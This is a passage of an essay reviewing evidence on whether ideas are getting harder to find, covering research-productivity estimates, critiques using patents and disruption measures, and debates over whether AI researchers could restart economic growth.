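People often miss the difference between the last two columns. Research productivity falls faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet chips have a far lower β. The reason is that β measures the fall for each percent of progress, while the column beside it measures the fall for each year. To get β, divide the yearly fall by the yearly rate of progress:

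Chips: 6.8% ÷ 35% ≈ 0.2

US economy: 5.1% ÷ 1.5% ≈ 3.4

The published article gives 3.1 for the economy, the figure most later work uses. The gap is small, since TFP growth of 1.65% a year instead of 1.5% would produce it.

Each time the number of transistors on a chip doubles, research productivity falls by only about 13%. But the number doubled more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18 overall. TFP, by contrast, only about tripled in seven decades, which is a little over one and a half doublings. Research productivity fell by about 90% with each of those doublings.

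Bloom and his co-authors suggest that firms kept expanding chip research, even as its productivity fell quickly, because computers are useful almost everywhere and demand for better chips grew fast enough to justify the rising cost. This expansion lowered research productivity, but the research produced enormous progress.

With a β of 0.2, permanently doubling the number of chip researchers would eventually put 32 times as many transistors on a chip as otherwise. The same doubling across the economy, where β is 3.1, would raise TFP by only about 25%. Apart from the odd result for cotton, extra research effort yields a larger percentage gain in chips than in any other field in the study.

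A chip with 32 times as many transistors isn't necessarily 32 times as useful. If a chip needed four times as many transistors to be twice as useful, usefulness would grow half as fast as the transistor count, and β would be 0.4. β depends on what we choose to measure, so comparisons between fields are only as reliable as the measures used. Still, this choice alone can hardly explain the gap between 0.2 and 3.1.

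### Percentages and fixed amounts

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues also object mainly to the choice of measure. They argue that Bloom et al. define an idea as something that raises technology by a fixed percentage, and that this assumption produces the result. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors a year with 18 times the researchers.

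Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes the same objection less formally. It argues that since chips had become tens of millions of times denser since the early 1970s, it should be no surprise that the next doubling took about 25 times as many researchers as the first.

The objection is correct for chips. The study shows that doubling the number of transistors got harder, but it doesn't show that chip designers were running out of things to discover.

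The objection weakens the result for the whole economy much less, because β there is above 1, which means each researcher's contribution shrinks even when measured in fixed amounts. TFP roughly tripled over the period, so that contribution fell by a factor of about 14 (41 ÷ 3). The same calculation for corn, on the narrow measure, gives a factor of about 30, so research got harder by either definition in both cases.

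Thomas Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) applies the idea to TFP itself, arguing that over long periods TFP tends to grow by roughly constant amounts rather than by the constant percentages economists expect. If TFP rises by two points a year, growth is 2% when the index stands at 100 and 1% when it reaches 200. On this view, some decline in percentage growth is normal. But that decline would be gradual, so additive growth cannot account for the sudden drop after 1973. It also doesn't explain why the United States needed 23 times as many researchers.

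Guzey and his co-authors' criticism is stronger for medicine. Bloom and his co-authors switched from percentages to years of life there because life expectancy has risen by a fairly steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950. Guzey and his co-authors argue that this fits the definition of an idea to the pace of progress that happened to occur, so the number of researchers alone determines the result. They also calculate that under a different assumption, in which each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last, medical research productivity rose 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006 instead of falling. An assumption of this kind is plausible because the risk of death rises steeply with age. The medical results therefore add little to the general case that research productivity is falling.

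### Old fields and new ones

Guzey and his co-authors also question what studies of single technologies can show. Two hundred years ago, a researcher using the same method might have found mechanical gears ever harder to improve, without foreseeing the transistor. Bloom himself told the economist Tyler Cowen in an interview that individual fields will obviously slow down, and that the question is whether enough new ones appear to make up for it.

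The national figures include the gains from new fields, so if those gains had fully made up for the slowing of old fields, TFP growth should have risen along with research effort. The studies of chips and crops make it hard to argue that research only looks less productive because it is spread over more products.

This evidence doesn't rule out the possibility that all the additional researchers went into improving existing products, while a constant number kept inventing new kinds of product as productively as ever. Bloom and his co-authors think this unlikely, because no growth model they know of predicts it when the population is growing. I don't find that very convincing, since economists might not have written the model yet. But it would be odd if a 23-fold expansion of research had added nobody to the search for new products.

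The study also leans towards mature technologies, which have the longest records. In the cancer data, research productivity rose for a decade before it fell. Other young fields might well follow the same pattern, and a study of long-established crops would miss the early rise.

### How large could the errors be?

The main result of Bloom and colleagues could hold even if TFP is a very bad measure of innovation. Guzey and his co-authors call it a terrible one, and it certainly has serious faults, as falling TFP in Italy and Spain shows. According to a 2025 presentation of the published article, Bloom and colleagues answer such doubts by asking how large an error would have to be to overturn the result. Measured effort often grows by 5% to 7% a year, so it doubles every 10 to 15 years. If research productivity were constant, the growth rate of technology would have to double just as often.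 An economy that started at 2% a year and increased its effort 23-fold would end up growing at 46% a year, and statisticians would presumably have noticed such fast growth even with a poor measure.

Errors in measuring effort could be more serious. If the national accounts missed much of the research done in the 1930s by lone inventors or on the factory floor, effort grew less than the study estimates. Bloom and his co-authors acknowledge this risk, and their chip estimates include early firms such as Fairchild that have since disappeared. They also checked the wage method using data on manufacturing firms. When they counted scientists directly, research productivity fell by 6.0% a year, compared with 7.8% in their main estimate for those firms.

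The fall in research productivity is much better established than the value of β. If true research effort in the 1930s was five times the official amount, then effort rose about 5-fold instead of 23-fold, research productivity fell by a factor of 8, and β for the economy is about 1.9 instead of 3.4. If true TFP growth was also one percentage point higher throughout, β would be roughly 1. Permanently doubling research effort would then double TFP in the long run, instead of raising it by a quarter as it would with a β of 3.4. I chose these errors to be large, and I don't think both are likely.

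Duplication adds further uncertainty, because economists can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from steady growth in effort and technology. Estimating them separately would require good data on periods when research effort suddenly rose or fell, which few fields have. The calculation also attributes the whole decline to rising difficulty. If part of the decline had a temporary cause, the lasting β is lower, and the long-run formula underestimates growth.

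The effect on chips is smaller. If research productivity fell by a factor of 8 instead of 18, β would be 0.14, and if it fell by a factor of 26, β would be 0.22. Even the extreme figure for Intel alone implies a β of only 0.4.

### Evidence from other countries

Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund's *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (2020) repeats the company analysis for China and Germany and finds that research productivity fell in both, so the decline is not limited to American institutions.

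The Chinese evidence is harder to interpret because a firm in a country that is catching up can grow quickly by adopting foreign technology, then has to do more of its own research as it approaches the best foreign firms. Its research productivity would fall even if new discoveries were as easy to make as ever. The German result is closer to a test of the American one, though it shares the problem that a firm's sales can grow for many reasons.

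### What more researchers could do

Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity?* (2020) calls the study's answer pessimistic. That seems fair if all researchers are human, because no country can double its research workforce every 13 years indefinitely. Bloom and his co-authors suggest that slower growth in research effort may already have contributed to the worldwide productivity slowdown.

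With a β of 3.1 and no duplication, TFP growth of 5% a year would require research effort to grow by 15.5% a year, doubling about every four and a half years. Universities can't supply researchers nearly that fast, but companies might be able to if they can add AI researchers simply by buying more computers. A high β therefore raises the amount of AI research needed for faster growth but doesn't rule out that growth.

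Whether AI researchers would face the same β depends on why research productivity fell, and comparing effort with results cannot show why. If it fell because the easy discoveries are gone, AI systems will find the remaining ones hard too, even if they work faster. If it fell because people need ever more years of study to reach the frontier, AI might avoid much of the problem, since a developer can copy a trained system. And if companies now do more research to protect their market position than to invent, giving them AI researchers may just produce more of this protective research.

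## Evidence from patents, papers and firms

Bloom and his co-authors compare research spending with growth, and attribute the widening gap between them to ideas getting harder to find. But firms might be finding as many ideas as ever and getting less growth out of them. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, try to distinguish between these explanations by counting patents as an intermediate step between research spending and growth.

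### Patents per research dollar

The data cover nearly all private American employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021. They link confidential Census Bureau records on firms' sales, staff and research spending to the patents each firm received. Many earlier studies used only listed companies or only manufacturers, samples that now miss much of American invention. Manufacturers' share of patents fell from over 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s.

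Since many patents are trivial, Fort and colleagues also count how often other firms cite each patent. They also identify "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. The top 5% of patents since 1836 qualify, and an essay in Asterisk lists the elevator, the typewriter and the telephone among them.

| Measure | Late 1970s | Mid-2010s |
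|---|---|---|
| Research spending after inflation (late 1970s = 1) | 1 | 2.9 |
| Patents per research dollar (late 1970s = 1) | 1 | about 1.5 |
| Rise in a firm's patents when its research spending rises by 1% | 0.26% | 0.48% |
| Extra growth in sales per worker when a firm's stock of patents grows 10 points faster | 1.2 points | 3.7 points |

In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its research spending typically got about 20% more patents. By the mid-2010s it got about 39% more. These are correlations, and a promising project may lead a firm to both spend more and patent more. But this effect could explain the upward trend only if it had grown over time.

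Some measures improved, but patents per research dollar at listed companies were lower at the end of the period than at the start, so the older studies that found a decline were probably right about the firms they examined. Breakthrough patents per dollar rose sharply with the personal computer and the internet, then fell, but stayed above their starting level.

Fort and colleagues also estimated whether the average firm was getting fewer patents than its research effort would predict. They found a clear long-run decline in only two of 18 versions of this test, but one of those two was the most direct version, which uses plain patent counts and research spending.

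The Asterisk essay uses a 2025 version of the study to argue that ideas have become harder to sell but not harder to find. It notes that the stock market value of the average patent had fallen even as breakthroughs per dollar rose. The 2026 version gives less support to the claim that ideas are harder to sell, because the link between a firm's patents and its growth became stronger. The part of growth that declined was common to all patenting firms, whatever their own patents.

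### Patent counts and growth rates

Fort and colleagues thank Bloom and Charles Jones for comments, but neither seems to have published a reply. Much of the conflict between the two studies comes from their measuring different things. Fort and colleagues divide the number of new patents by research spending, whereas Bloom and his co-authors divide the growth rate of technology by the number of researchers.

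Suppose 100 researchers produce 50 patents a year in a country that already has 1,000. The stock of patents grows by 5% a year. Later, 300 researchers produce 225 patents a year, but the stock has reached 7,500, so it grows by only 3%. Patents per researcher have risen by half, as in the American data, but research productivity in Bloom's sense has fallen by a factor of five.

In the idea production function, the number of new ideas per researcher rises with the level of technology (A) whenever β is below 1. So if each patent adds about the same amount to technology, the patent data are evidence against a β of 3.1 but are compatible with a β of, say, 0.5. They don't show that a constant number of researchers could sustain constant growth.

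Fort and colleagues acknowledge this difference but respond that the growth rate of the national stock of patents increased over the period, with large swings. But research spending nearly tripled. If β were zero and there were no duplication, the growth rate of the stock should have nearly tripled too, and they do not claim that it did.

Their own breakdown of sales growth is similar to Bloom's result. Patents predict 1 percentage point of growth among patenting firms from 1977 to 1982 and 2 points from 2012 to 2017, with no steady rise in between. Over the four decades, patents account for 27% of these firms' growth. The breakdown leaves out sales made abroad and any benefit to other firms, so it probably understates what research contributed. Even so, it is hard to conclude from these figures that tripling research tripled growth.

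The blog post *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* objects more generally to Bloom's method. It compares research to a car's fuel. If the car burns more fuel without accelerating faster, the engine may be wearing out or the car may be going uphill. Similarly, β reflects every reason growth has not kept up with research.

If a 1% improvement in technology raises measured productivity by k percent, growth data determine only the ratio β ÷ k. A β of 3.1 with k at 1 therefore fits the record exactly as well as a β of 1 with k at about 0.32. In the second case, permanently doubling the number of researchers eventually doubles the level of technology, but this raises productivity by only 25%, the same as in the first case.

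So as long as k is stable, a forecast is the same whether ideas are hard to find or have little effect once found. The distinction matters if k has fallen for reasons unrelated to research, such as weaker competition, because a government might be able to reverse the fall.

### Competition and the spread of ideas

National productivity depends partly on which firms people work for. If each worker makes 10 units an hour at one firm and 20 at another, and the firms employ the same number of people, the average is 15. If the more productive firm grows to employ three quarters of the workers, the average rises to 17.5 without any new ideas.

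This process seems to have weakened in the United States. As Asterisk reports, Ryan Decker and co-authors found in 2017 that the average firm's productivity was still growing at its old rate, but that less productive firms had gained market share. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates compared possible causes of the decline in business dynamism, including taxes, research subsidies and the cost of starting a firm. They attributed nearly all of the decline to lagging firms catching up with market leaders more slowly.

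Akcigit and Ates interpret this as weaker diffusion of knowledge. According to the essay, their model represents catching up only as a probability, so anything that holds back lagging firms would look the same. Fort and colleagues also suspect that ideas spread less than they used to. Firms with more than 10,000 workers produced about 70% of breakthrough patents at the end of the period they study, up from 59% in the 1990s. These firms may have become better at keeping rivals from using their ideas.

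Weak diffusion is a plausible cause of the recent slowdown, but not of most of the long fall in research productivity. The evidence for weak diffusion mainly concerns the years after 1980, and the number of American researchers had already grown severalfold by then without raising growth. Research has tripled since 1977, and for β to be zero over that period, weak diffusion would have had to cancel about two thirds of potential growth.

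Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* applies this finding to AI. It argues that a large increase in ideas from AI might not produce a boom, because slow diffusion, an ageing population and regulation would still hold firms back. The group employs Goldschlag, one of Fort's co-authors, so its reading of the study is not independent.

It also goes further than the study's results. Fort and colleagues find that the common drag on growth is separate from the effect of patents and does not reduce it. If that pattern held, extra inventions would raise growth as much as before, but from a lower base.

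Poor diffusion could also waste a fixed share of each invention's value. Suppose an invention raises productivity by 10%, but only in firms that make up 5% of the economy. The national gain is 0.5%. If AI researchers came up with two such inventions instead of one, the gain would rise to about 1%, but neither invention would spread any further. More research can therefore raise growth without fixing weak diffusion. It helps less where a bottleneck has a fixed capacity. If hospitals can run only so many clinical trials, more candidate drugs will mostly lengthen the queue.

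Rivalry between firms could also reduce the gains. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) used Census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and found that research had become much more effective at raising a firm's own productivity. They conclude that the results of research must also have become obsolete faster, and they find that technological rivalry rose sharply.

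On this account, a firm might buy AI researchers mainly to keep up with competitors that have done the same. Customers still gain when a better product replaces an older one, but they gain much less when two firms race to make the same discovery. Estimates from single firms could therefore overstate the gains when all firms expand their research at once.

### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth models) argued in 2009 that each generation of researchers has to learn more before it can add anything new. He found that inventors were older when they made their first invention, specialised more and worked in larger teams. Fort and colleagues note that he used a model, rather than data on output, to connect these trends to growth.

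Later work mostly supports him. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* summarises a literature review by the economist Matt Clancy, who found fairly strong evidence that researchers are specialising more, teams are growing and papers are citing more previous work. The evidence on age is more mixed for patents.

Longer training cannot explain much of the decline by itself. Someone who reaches the research frontier at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 has 35 productive years instead of 40, a loss of an eighth. Larger teams could matter much more. If a project that once needed one person now needs five specialists, output per researcher falls by a factor of five, even if the project is as valuable as before. That is still far less than the 41-fold decline in the national figures, even though five is a generous estimate of how much teams have grown.

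AI seems well suited to this problem. A trained system is easy to copy, and a single system can combine specialities that would otherwise need several people, who would have to spend time explaining things to each other. If the burden of knowledge is a large part of β, AI researchers would face a lower β than human ones.

The benefit is less certain if people still have to come up with the ideas. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, model this case. AI condenses existing knowledge, and human researchers then recombine what remains into new ideas. The amount that reaches researchers, x, is the total stock of knowledge divided by the level of AI technology. Leaving out a scaling constant, their equation is:

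research productivity = F × exp(a × ln x − b × (ln x)²)

Here F is a constant, a measures how strongly existing knowledge inspires people, and b measures how strongly it burdens them. Productivity rises with x at first and then falls.

For example, set a and b to 1, so that productivity peaks when x is about 1.6. A researcher with an x of 10 is only 4% as productive as she would be at the peak. AI that halves x from 10 to 5 makes her more than seven times as productive. But halving x from 1 to 0.5 cuts her productivity by about 70%, because the AI has filtered out material that would have given her ideas.

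This example holds the stock of knowledge fixed. When Mi and colleagues let it grow, faster AI progress raises research productivity if the condensed knowledge is very scarce or very abundant, but lowers it in a middle range, which they call the "AI trap".

Long-run growth rises even in the trap, because more people move into research. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, since Mi and colleagues assume a rate of AI progress and growth in the model is proportional to it. They also assume that only people can have new ideas. The model may describe AI as a research assistant, but it doesn't show what would happen if AI replaced the researcher.

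### Less able recruits and scarce equipment

A country that wants 23 times as many researchers will probably have to hire people less suited to the work. Suppose the first 100 researchers make two discoveries a year each and the next 900 make one each. Total discoveries rise from 200 to 1,100, but the average per researcher falls from 2 to 1.1, which could be mistaken for evidence that ideas had become harder to find.

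Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu modelled this effect in 2024. As Fort and colleagues summarise the model, research productivity declines temporarily while workers of differing ability increasingly choose research over production. The decline should end once the share of people in research stops growing.

Selection can explain only part of the decline. Even if everyone hired since the 1930s had discovered nothing, a 23-fold expansion would have cut average output by a factor of 23, but it fell by a factor of 41. The true effect of selection must be far smaller than a factor of 23, and the wage adjustment in Bloom's method already removes some of it.

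Selection would not lower the average ability of AI researchers, because every copy of a system is equally able. If weaker recruits explain part of the measured decline, the true β is below 3.1, and AI systems as good as established scientists would raise growth by more than the usual estimate implies. Later copies might still achieve less if earlier ones had taken the most promising projects, but the cause would be duplication or rising difficulty rather than a lack of talent.

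Fort and colleagues also mention recent papers that attribute the slowdown to a shortage of research equipment. If researchers and equipment complement each other, adding researchers without adding laboratories makes each researcher less productive. Adding AI systems without adding laboratories would have the same effect in biology or materials science, though perhaps not in mathematics, where researchers need little equipment.

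### Disruptive papers and patents

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk argued in 2023 that papers and patents have become less disruptive, meaning that new work increasingly builds on old work instead of replacing it. They measured this with the CD index, which runs from −1 to 1. A paper's index is based on all later works that cite the paper, anything in its reference list, or both. It equals the number that cite only the paper, minus the number that cite both the paper and its references, divided by the total. If six works cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only its references, the index is (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4.

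Funk and Jason Owen-Smith examined 2.9 million US patents from 1977 to 2005 and found that the average patent had become less disruptive, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of studies on the question. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) cites another study, of 3.4 million patents from 1980 to 2010, in which the average disruptiveness index fell by 79% to almost 100%, depending on the field.

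Holst and co-authors argued in 2024 that data errors produce much of this decline. A work with no recorded references gets a score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because the database has no references of its own that later works could also cite. If such works make up 20% of an old sample and 5% of a newer one, and all other works score 0.05, the average falls from 0.24 to about 0.10, a drop of nearly 60% without any change in the science.

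*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* replies that even the critics' corrected models show a statistically significant decline for both papers and patents. This is good evidence against the claim that there was no decline, but weaker evidence of its size, because with millions of papers a very small change can be statistically significant. Both sides could be right if data errors exaggerated a real but modest decline.

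Evidence that does not depend on the CD index also suggests a modest change. The same paper cites a study of 2.6 million physics and social science papers, which found that turnover among each field's core concepts fell by about 16% between 1965 and 2016. Breakthrough patents, which Fort and colleagues identify by their wording, have not become rarer per research dollar since the 1970s.

Less disruption does not necessarily mean less growth. Moore's law, for example, continued for decades largely because chip makers kept refining the same basic device. Much of that work would probably count as consolidation on a citation-based measure.

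If disruption has declined, larger teams may be one reason. *Below the Surface* (2026) cites a 2019 study of 65 million papers, patents and software products, which found that small teams tend to disrupt while large teams tend to develop existing ideas. *Below the Surface* also suggests that the large number of papers makes it hard for new ideas to get attention, because citations go to works that are already famous.

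AI could have opposing effects here. A scientist who can rely on AI for unfamiliar methods might need fewer co-authors, which would favour small teams. But she might also publish more papers, making it even harder for readers to notice the original ones.

### What happens when scientists use AI

Hao and co-authors studied natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 (cited in Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026, *Bridging Distant Ideas*). They found that scientists who adopted AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics studied narrowed by 4.63%.

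AI probably doesn't explain all of the difference in output, since productive scientists with large laboratories may adopt new tools sooner. The number of papers is also a poor measure of discovery. The narrowing of topics is small by comparison, but it could matter if many more papers cover slightly fewer topics, because scientists would duplicate each other's work more often. That would lower the duplication parameter, λ.

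The narrowing probably occurs because AI works best where data are plentiful. The effect can reverse when AI supplies the missing data. AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hill and Stein, who found that after AlphaFold2 was introduced, basic research on proteins whose shapes had been unknown increased relative to research on proteins whose shapes were already known.

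Drug development is an intermediate case, in which AI speeds up discovery most for drugs of medium novelty and in firms that know the field well enough to discard false leads. For now, AI seems to add to expert knowledge more than it replaces it, though much of this evidence concerns specialised prediction tools rather than systems that can carry out a whole research project.

Bazzichi and colleagues then ask how AI would change which research projects firms choose. In their model, a firm can combine ideas from neighbouring fields, which usually works but yields small improvements, or from distant fields, which often fails but yields large improvements when it works. AI raises the chance of success for all combinations, and proportionally more for distant ones.

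As AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, firms may therefore become more ambitious at first. But their competitors have AI too, so new products replace old ones faster, and the inventor of a radical product has less time to profit from it. A radical success also gives rivals more to build on. Past a certain level of automation, firms may go back to small improvements.

Joshua Gans, an economist whose models Bazzichi and colleagues also describe, finds nearly the opposite pattern. In his work, weak AI makes it easier to fill gaps in well-understood fields, so scientists become less adventurous, and only highly capable AI leads them to attempt more novel work.

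The two models differ because Bazzichi and colleagues focus on competition between innovators, while Gans focuses on how well AI can fill the gaps between known facts. Nobody has yet tested either prediction at high levels of automation.

More adventurous research does not guarantee faster growth in either model. In Gans's model, highly capable AI can slow growth by leading scientists to work so far from existing knowledge that knowledge becomes sparse. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, growth can keep rising after firms return to small improvements, as long as the improvements come often enough. In some of their simulations, the improvements come too rarely and growth slows.

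## How the findings were turned into arguments about AI

In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), John Fernald and Charles Jones expected American growth to slow once schooling and the share of people in research stopped rising, but they also gave reasons why it might not. China and India might supply enough new researchers for another few decades of rapid growth. More speculatively, artificial intelligence might let machines replace workers to some extent, which could raise growth.

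The two forecasts are compatible, because growth slows if people keep doing the research and may speed up if machines take it over. Most other writers have used the rising cost of ideas to defend only one forecast.

### The slow-growth arguments

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had predicted a "singularity" around 2045, when self-improving machines would far surpass human intelligence. *The Pace Of Progress* (The Dish, 2011) quotes him as expecting the 21st century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at today's rate.

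AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks Allen and Greaves' argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. Programmers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, by duplicating a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively. But they thought science slows as it goes deeper, an effect they called the "complexity brake", because each advance requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories.

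The brake that Allen and Greaves describe resembles the burden of knowledge that Benjamin Jones found among inventors. Their argument is weaker where it assumes that capable AI depends on understanding the brain. Developers have since trained systems to write software and hold conversations without first working out how the brain does either. Allen and Greaves therefore seem to have been wrong about the route to capable AI, though their brake could still slow the improvement of these systems.

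In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh distinguishes two possibilities: AI algorithms might get harder to improve, or the subjects that AI studies might get harder. He also points out that a machine could improve itself infinitely many times and still end up only modestly better. If successive improvements add 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on of its original ability, it never exceeds twice that ability.

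In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), François Chollet, who later created the deep-learning library Keras, argued that the number of scientists had grown exponentially for centuries while science as a whole had advanced at a roughly constant pace, judged by its impact. He gave the example of physics, which he said had made no more progress between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous fifty years.

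He explained this with a simulation of a field with 100 possible discoveries, each assigned a random value and a random amount of effort needed to make it. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with the same total effort available, and pick the most valuable set of remaining discoveries they can make with it. On average, the first researcher collected 801 points of value, the second 310 and the third 246.

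Chollet then imagined an AI that rewrites its own code. Each discovery makes the AI faster, but each is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, so the total it can ever learn is finite. Its speed levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking, so progress falls towards zero. If somebody gives the AI exponentially growing computing resources, it can keep progressing at a steady pace or faster.

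The simulation doesn't quite support this. Chollet calls the decline exponential, but value fell by 61% from the first researcher to the second and by only 21% from the second to the third. The simulation also assumes a ceiling, since its pool of 100 discoveries must run out however clever the researchers are. The idea production function has no ceiling. For any constant β above zero, exponentially growing research eventually produces exponential growth in technology. So if progress kept a constant pace despite exponentially more researchers, ideas would be getting harder to find even faster than Bloom and his co-authors' model allows. It seems more likely that Chollet's "impact" and the economists' TFP measure different things.

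Chollet's exception for growing computing resources may matter more than his rule. He assumes that people supply the computers, but an AI could pay for its own if its discoveries earned money or made chips cheaper.

Chollet returned to the subject in November 2017 with *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that civilisation already improves its own ability to solve problems, and that science is possibly the closest thing to a self-improving AI that we can observe. In his account, science progresses at a constant pace because bottlenecks arise, training takes longer and researchers specialise more narrowly. AI would be one more tool in this process and would leave the pace roughly unchanged.

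The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes a more limited claim. His argument runs as follows:

1. An intelligence explosion requires growth in machine intelligence to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.
2. In nearly every field, each further gain eventually takes more research than the last.
3. The main cause lies in the problems themselves, so AI researchers would face it too.
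4. Anyone who predicts an explosion therefore needs very strong evidence, and leading advocates have not supplied it.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. Drug companies, for example, won approval for over forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but for less than one in the 2000s. He accepts that part of the decline comes from the difficulty of handling large amounts of knowledge, which AI would do better than people, but even a better researcher would find the easy discoveries already made. Philippe Aghion and co-authors used the same image in a 2017 working paper, as Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) notes.

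Thorstad argues that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes very large over many cycles of self-improvement. The size of the decline depends on β. If there is no duplication, keeping growth constant through a thousandfold improvement would take about 2 billion times the original research effort with a β of 3.1, the estimate for the US economy. It would take only four times the original effort with a β of 0.2, the estimate for computer chips, even though Thorstad cites chips as a leading example of declining research productivity.

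Diminishing research productivity does not by itself show that progress will slow, because progress also depends on how much research people and machines do. In a footnote, Thorstad explains that diminishing productivity describes what a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research AI systems could supply. Bottlenecks and physical limits, which he discusses separately, might restrict that supply.

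*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) applies the argument to AI companies. It argues that the effort behind each improvement should fall as models automate more of their own development. Since companies' spending on computing and data has grown at least as fast as capabilities, the paper concludes that self-improvement is not happening. Rising spending is consistent with a process that people still control and pay for. But the paper also claims to refute the whole mechanism, which doesn't follow. Each improvement could require more research effort than the last and progress could still accelerate, if AI systems added research effort faster than the requirement grew.

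*How AI could slow scientific progress* argues that more research could even be harmful. It says science has been slowing, even though the number of scientific papers doubles every 12 years and the number of authors grows faster still. It compares using AI to produce more papers to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. This worry is reasonable if AI mainly helps scientists write more papers, but it is less convincing for AI that runs experiments or checks results, since those tasks might be what is slowing science down.

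### Cowen's forecasts

Tyler Cowen's forecasts are about economic growth, not machine intelligence. In 2023 he guessed that advanced AI would raise annual US growth by a quarter to half a percentage point. Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023) gives his illustration, in which income per person starts at about $80,000 and after fifty years reaches almost $215,000 with 2% growth, or almost $275,000 with 2.5%.

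Cowen noted that economic development in South Korea, China and India had brought many more potential researchers into the world economy, yet the United States grew faster in the 1960s than it did afterwards. He inferred that a large addition of intelligence from AI would not raise growth much either.

Fernald and Jones thought the same new researchers could help keep growth up. Growth figures alone cannot show which view is right, because nobody knows how fast the United States would have grown without those researchers. If β is above zero, growth would eventually have been slower without them, so flat or falling growth doesn't show that they contributed nothing. Cowen's comparison also works only if AI adds researchers about as gradually as Asian development did.

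By 2025 Cowen was relying on different arguments. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen 2025), he points to constraints outside the AI models and says that none of his views rest on pessimism about what the models can do. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs would still depend on how fast the Food and Drug Administration approved them. Where people and AI work together, the people would often be the weaker partner and limit the result. Slow-changing sectors such as government would also make up a growing share of the economy.

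TBPN Digest's *AI won't move the GDP needle as fast as hoped* (2026) reports that Cowen regards about half of the US economy as "perpetually sluggish", including government, higher education and much of healthcare. If that half gained nothing from AI, the other half would have to grow one percentage point faster to raise national growth by half a point. His central forecast in January 2026 was still half a point, though he thought a full point was possible. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reports much the same figure from a talk posted in June 2026, with growth rising from about 2% to 2.5%.

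These later arguments concern how fast an economy can use new ideas. They would hold even if ideas were not getting harder to find, so evidence about research effort does little to strengthen or weaken them. Some support a delay rather than a permanently small effect. Cowen says that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread and expects AI to spread faster, which would leave plenty of time for a large effect this century.

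Another of Cowen's reasons is that American growth has rarely been far from 2% a year since 1600. He admits he cannot fully explain this, but thinks anyone else who can't should hesitate to forecast something very different. That is a fair warning against confident predictions of explosive growth. It gives less support to any particular small number, and Cowen calls his own figure of half a percentage point "very much a guess".

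In a survey described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists similarly expected AI to improve a great deal by 2030 but predicted US output and TFP would stay close to their historical trends. They put the chance of exceptionally rapid AI progress at 14% and thought such progress could raise growth substantially.

In a 2026 article, Charles Jones says AI is likely to be the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). A few decades of modest effects would therefore not refute the restart reading, unless its supporters had predicted an earlier boom.

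### Why harder ideas do not imply stagnation

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress website, argues that people outside economics have misread Bloom and his co-authors. In *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, he accepts that ideas get harder to find but points out that people also get better at finding them, because there are now more researchers, with more money and better tools. Growth depends on the balance between this difficulty and ability, so rising difficulty alone cannot explain a slowdown.

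Progress was slowest in prehistory, when all the easy discoveries were still available, so the supply of easy discoveries cannot by itself explain the pace of progress. Crawford quotes a calculation by Romer, who supposed that income per person was $40,000 in 2000 and had grown by 2% a year for the previous thousand years. Income in the year 1000 would then have been a hundredth of a cent, far too little to live on, so growth must once have been much slower.

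Crawford thinks a good explanation of the slowdown must involve something that changed in the mid-twentieth century, and he suspects that scientific, corporate and legal institutions did. In a 2023 note, *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, he attributes part of the slowdown to the balance between the difficulty of finding ideas and the effort put into it. He also sees no reason why people's ability to find ideas should stop growing faster than the difficulty over the long term.

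Crawford is right that a high β is compatible with steady growth, as the long-run formula shows. His optimism about the future is harder to defend. Research effort could outpace difficulty in the past partly because the population grew and a rising share of it did research. World population growth has been slowing for over fifty years, and Crawford acknowledges that population will eventually limit the number of researchers. His argument explains why stagnation is not inevitable, but steady growth would still require a source of growing research effort.

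### The restart arguments

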